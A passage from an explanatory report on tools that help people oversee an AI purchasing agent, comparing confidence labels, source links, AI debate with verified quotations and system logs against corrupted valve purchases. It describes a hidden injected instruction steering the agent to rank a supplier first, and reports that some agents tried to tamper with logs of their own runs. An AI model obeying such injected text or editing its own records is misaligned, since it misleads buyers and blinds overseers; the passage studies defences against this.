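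BLIP might expose an injected instruction, though Lin and colleagues did not test this. If a hidden sentence is an instruction to rank a supplier first, it may be enough to reproduce the recommendation, and the buyer would see the instruction instead of the certificate. But BLIP might still return the certificate, because a model that reads about only one supplier will probably recommend that supplier. BLIP can run before anyone suspects a problem, unlike the forensic tools that trace a known error.

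### Confidence labels and source icons

A label takes almost no effort to read but gives the reader nothing to check. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about gardening, physics or medicine. The wrong medical answer gave the starting dose of a blood pressure drug as 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Some people saw only the answer, and others also saw a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, or icons with a sentence about how much the sources agreed.

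On a five-point accuracy scale, people rated right answers 3.78 on average and wrong answers 3.63, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. If they had accepted or rejected answers according to these ratings, their d' would have been about 0.16, close to guessing. Signs of high confidence raised the average rating from 3.62 to 3.77, with no evidence that the effect differed between right and wrong answers. Such signs make people more willing to accept an answer without helping them tell whether it is right.

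The experiment provides little evidence about sources that people can read, because the icons were part of a picture and nobody could open them. In separate interviews with eight people, participants preferred excerpts that showed exactly which text the answer had used. The interviews also revealed a risk of confidence labels. One person took "very confident" to mean that the system had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

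### Debate with verified quotations

An accurate excerpt can still mislead if the next sentence in the source changes its meaning. A single agent that has already chosen a supplier has little reason to show that sentence. In a debate, a second model argues for the other side and tries to find the omitted sentence.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had pairs of language models debate questions about long stories. Both models could read the story and argued for different answers over several rounds, and a judge who could not read it chose between them. Whenever a debater quoted the story, a program searched the text for those exact words and marked the quotation as verified if it found them. This prevents debaters from passing off invented quotations as genuine, but they can still quote selectively, and it is the opponent's job to expose that. For example, if one side quotes "passed at 16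 bar" from a certificate, the other can quote the later paragraph that limits the result to water at room temperature.

AI judges were right 76% of the time with debates and 48% of the time with neither the story nor a debate. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%. Judges also did better with debate than with a single adviser, who could quote from the story in the same way but argued for a wrong answer half the time. In a 2023 experiment by Julian Michael and colleagues, in which people did the debating, judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with a single adviser.

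A later study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) also found that AI judges did better with debate than with a single adviser assigned a random answer to defend, on every kind of task tested. Debate beat letting the judge answer alone on reading tasks where only the debaters had the text, but results were mixed on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. In the same year, Samuel Arnesen and colleagues found that AI judges became more accurate when models were trained to win debates, but not when single advisers were trained to persuade them. This fits the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which people accepted more wrong answers from a trained model that had no opponent.

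Not every version has worked. Fok and Weld list an experiment by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, which also used long reading passages, among those where explanations did not help people outperform the AI system.

In these reading experiments, the story was correct by definition. But in the valve purchase the certificate was planted, so verifying a quotation from it would only confirm that the supplier had written those words. If both debaters could read only the pages the agent had collected, the opponent might have nothing to quote against the certificate. The opponent would need to run its own searches, for example in the accreditation body's register.

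### What each display could expose in the valve purchase

None of these studies tested the displays on all four corrupted purchases. The table lists the faults each display could be expected to expose if the overseer looks at it.

| Display | Missing certificate | Misread certificate | Injected instruction | Planted page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpt copied from the source by software | Yes | Yes, if it includes the relevant line | No | No |
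| Link from each claim to its evidence | Yes | Yes | Only if it covers the comparison of offers | No |
| Alert when claim and source disagree | Yes | Yes, if the checker notices | Only if it checks the comparison | No |
| Counter-evidence from an independent search | Yes | Probably | Yes, if it finds the better offer | Yes, if it reaches a reliable register |
| Record logged by the system | Yes | Yes, with the text the agent read | Yes, if someone finds the instruction | Rarely |

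Software has to copy the excerpt, because a model that makes up a certificate can also make up a quotation from it. A short excerpt immediately shows that a certificate is for 10 bar, but it may not show that the certificate covers a different version of the valve, since the valve's model number could be elsewhere on the page.

Links for individual claims would help with the injected instruction only if the recommendation itself counted as a claim. "This valve passed at 16 bar" links to one page, but "this is the best of the five offers" should link to all five. A buyer who saw the offers side by side could notice that the agent had passed over a better one, even without finding the hidden text. An alert could make the same comparison, but only if its developers had set it to check the choice as well as the facts.

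A system log would show that no search or fetch ever returned the address cited for the missing certificate. It could also preserve the injected instruction, which was invisible to human visitors, along with the four rejected offers. The log would not by itself expose the planted page, because it would record only that the agent read a certificate for 16 bar. The agent must not be able to edit the log, since OpenAI's agents have sometimes tried to tamper with the records of their own runs. Logs are also long, so an overseer would need help finding the important parts, as AI reviewers did with the evidence graph.

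Only the independent search has a good chance of exposing the planted page, for the same reason that links to independent web pages helped people reject some of Theta's wrong answers. But a competitor could publish a false recall notice for an honest supplier, and the search would return it as counter-evidence, leading the buyer to reject a sound purchase. A register that suppliers cannot edit is therefore better evidence than another page from the open web, and looking up one laboratory in it takes far less time than opening 113 links.
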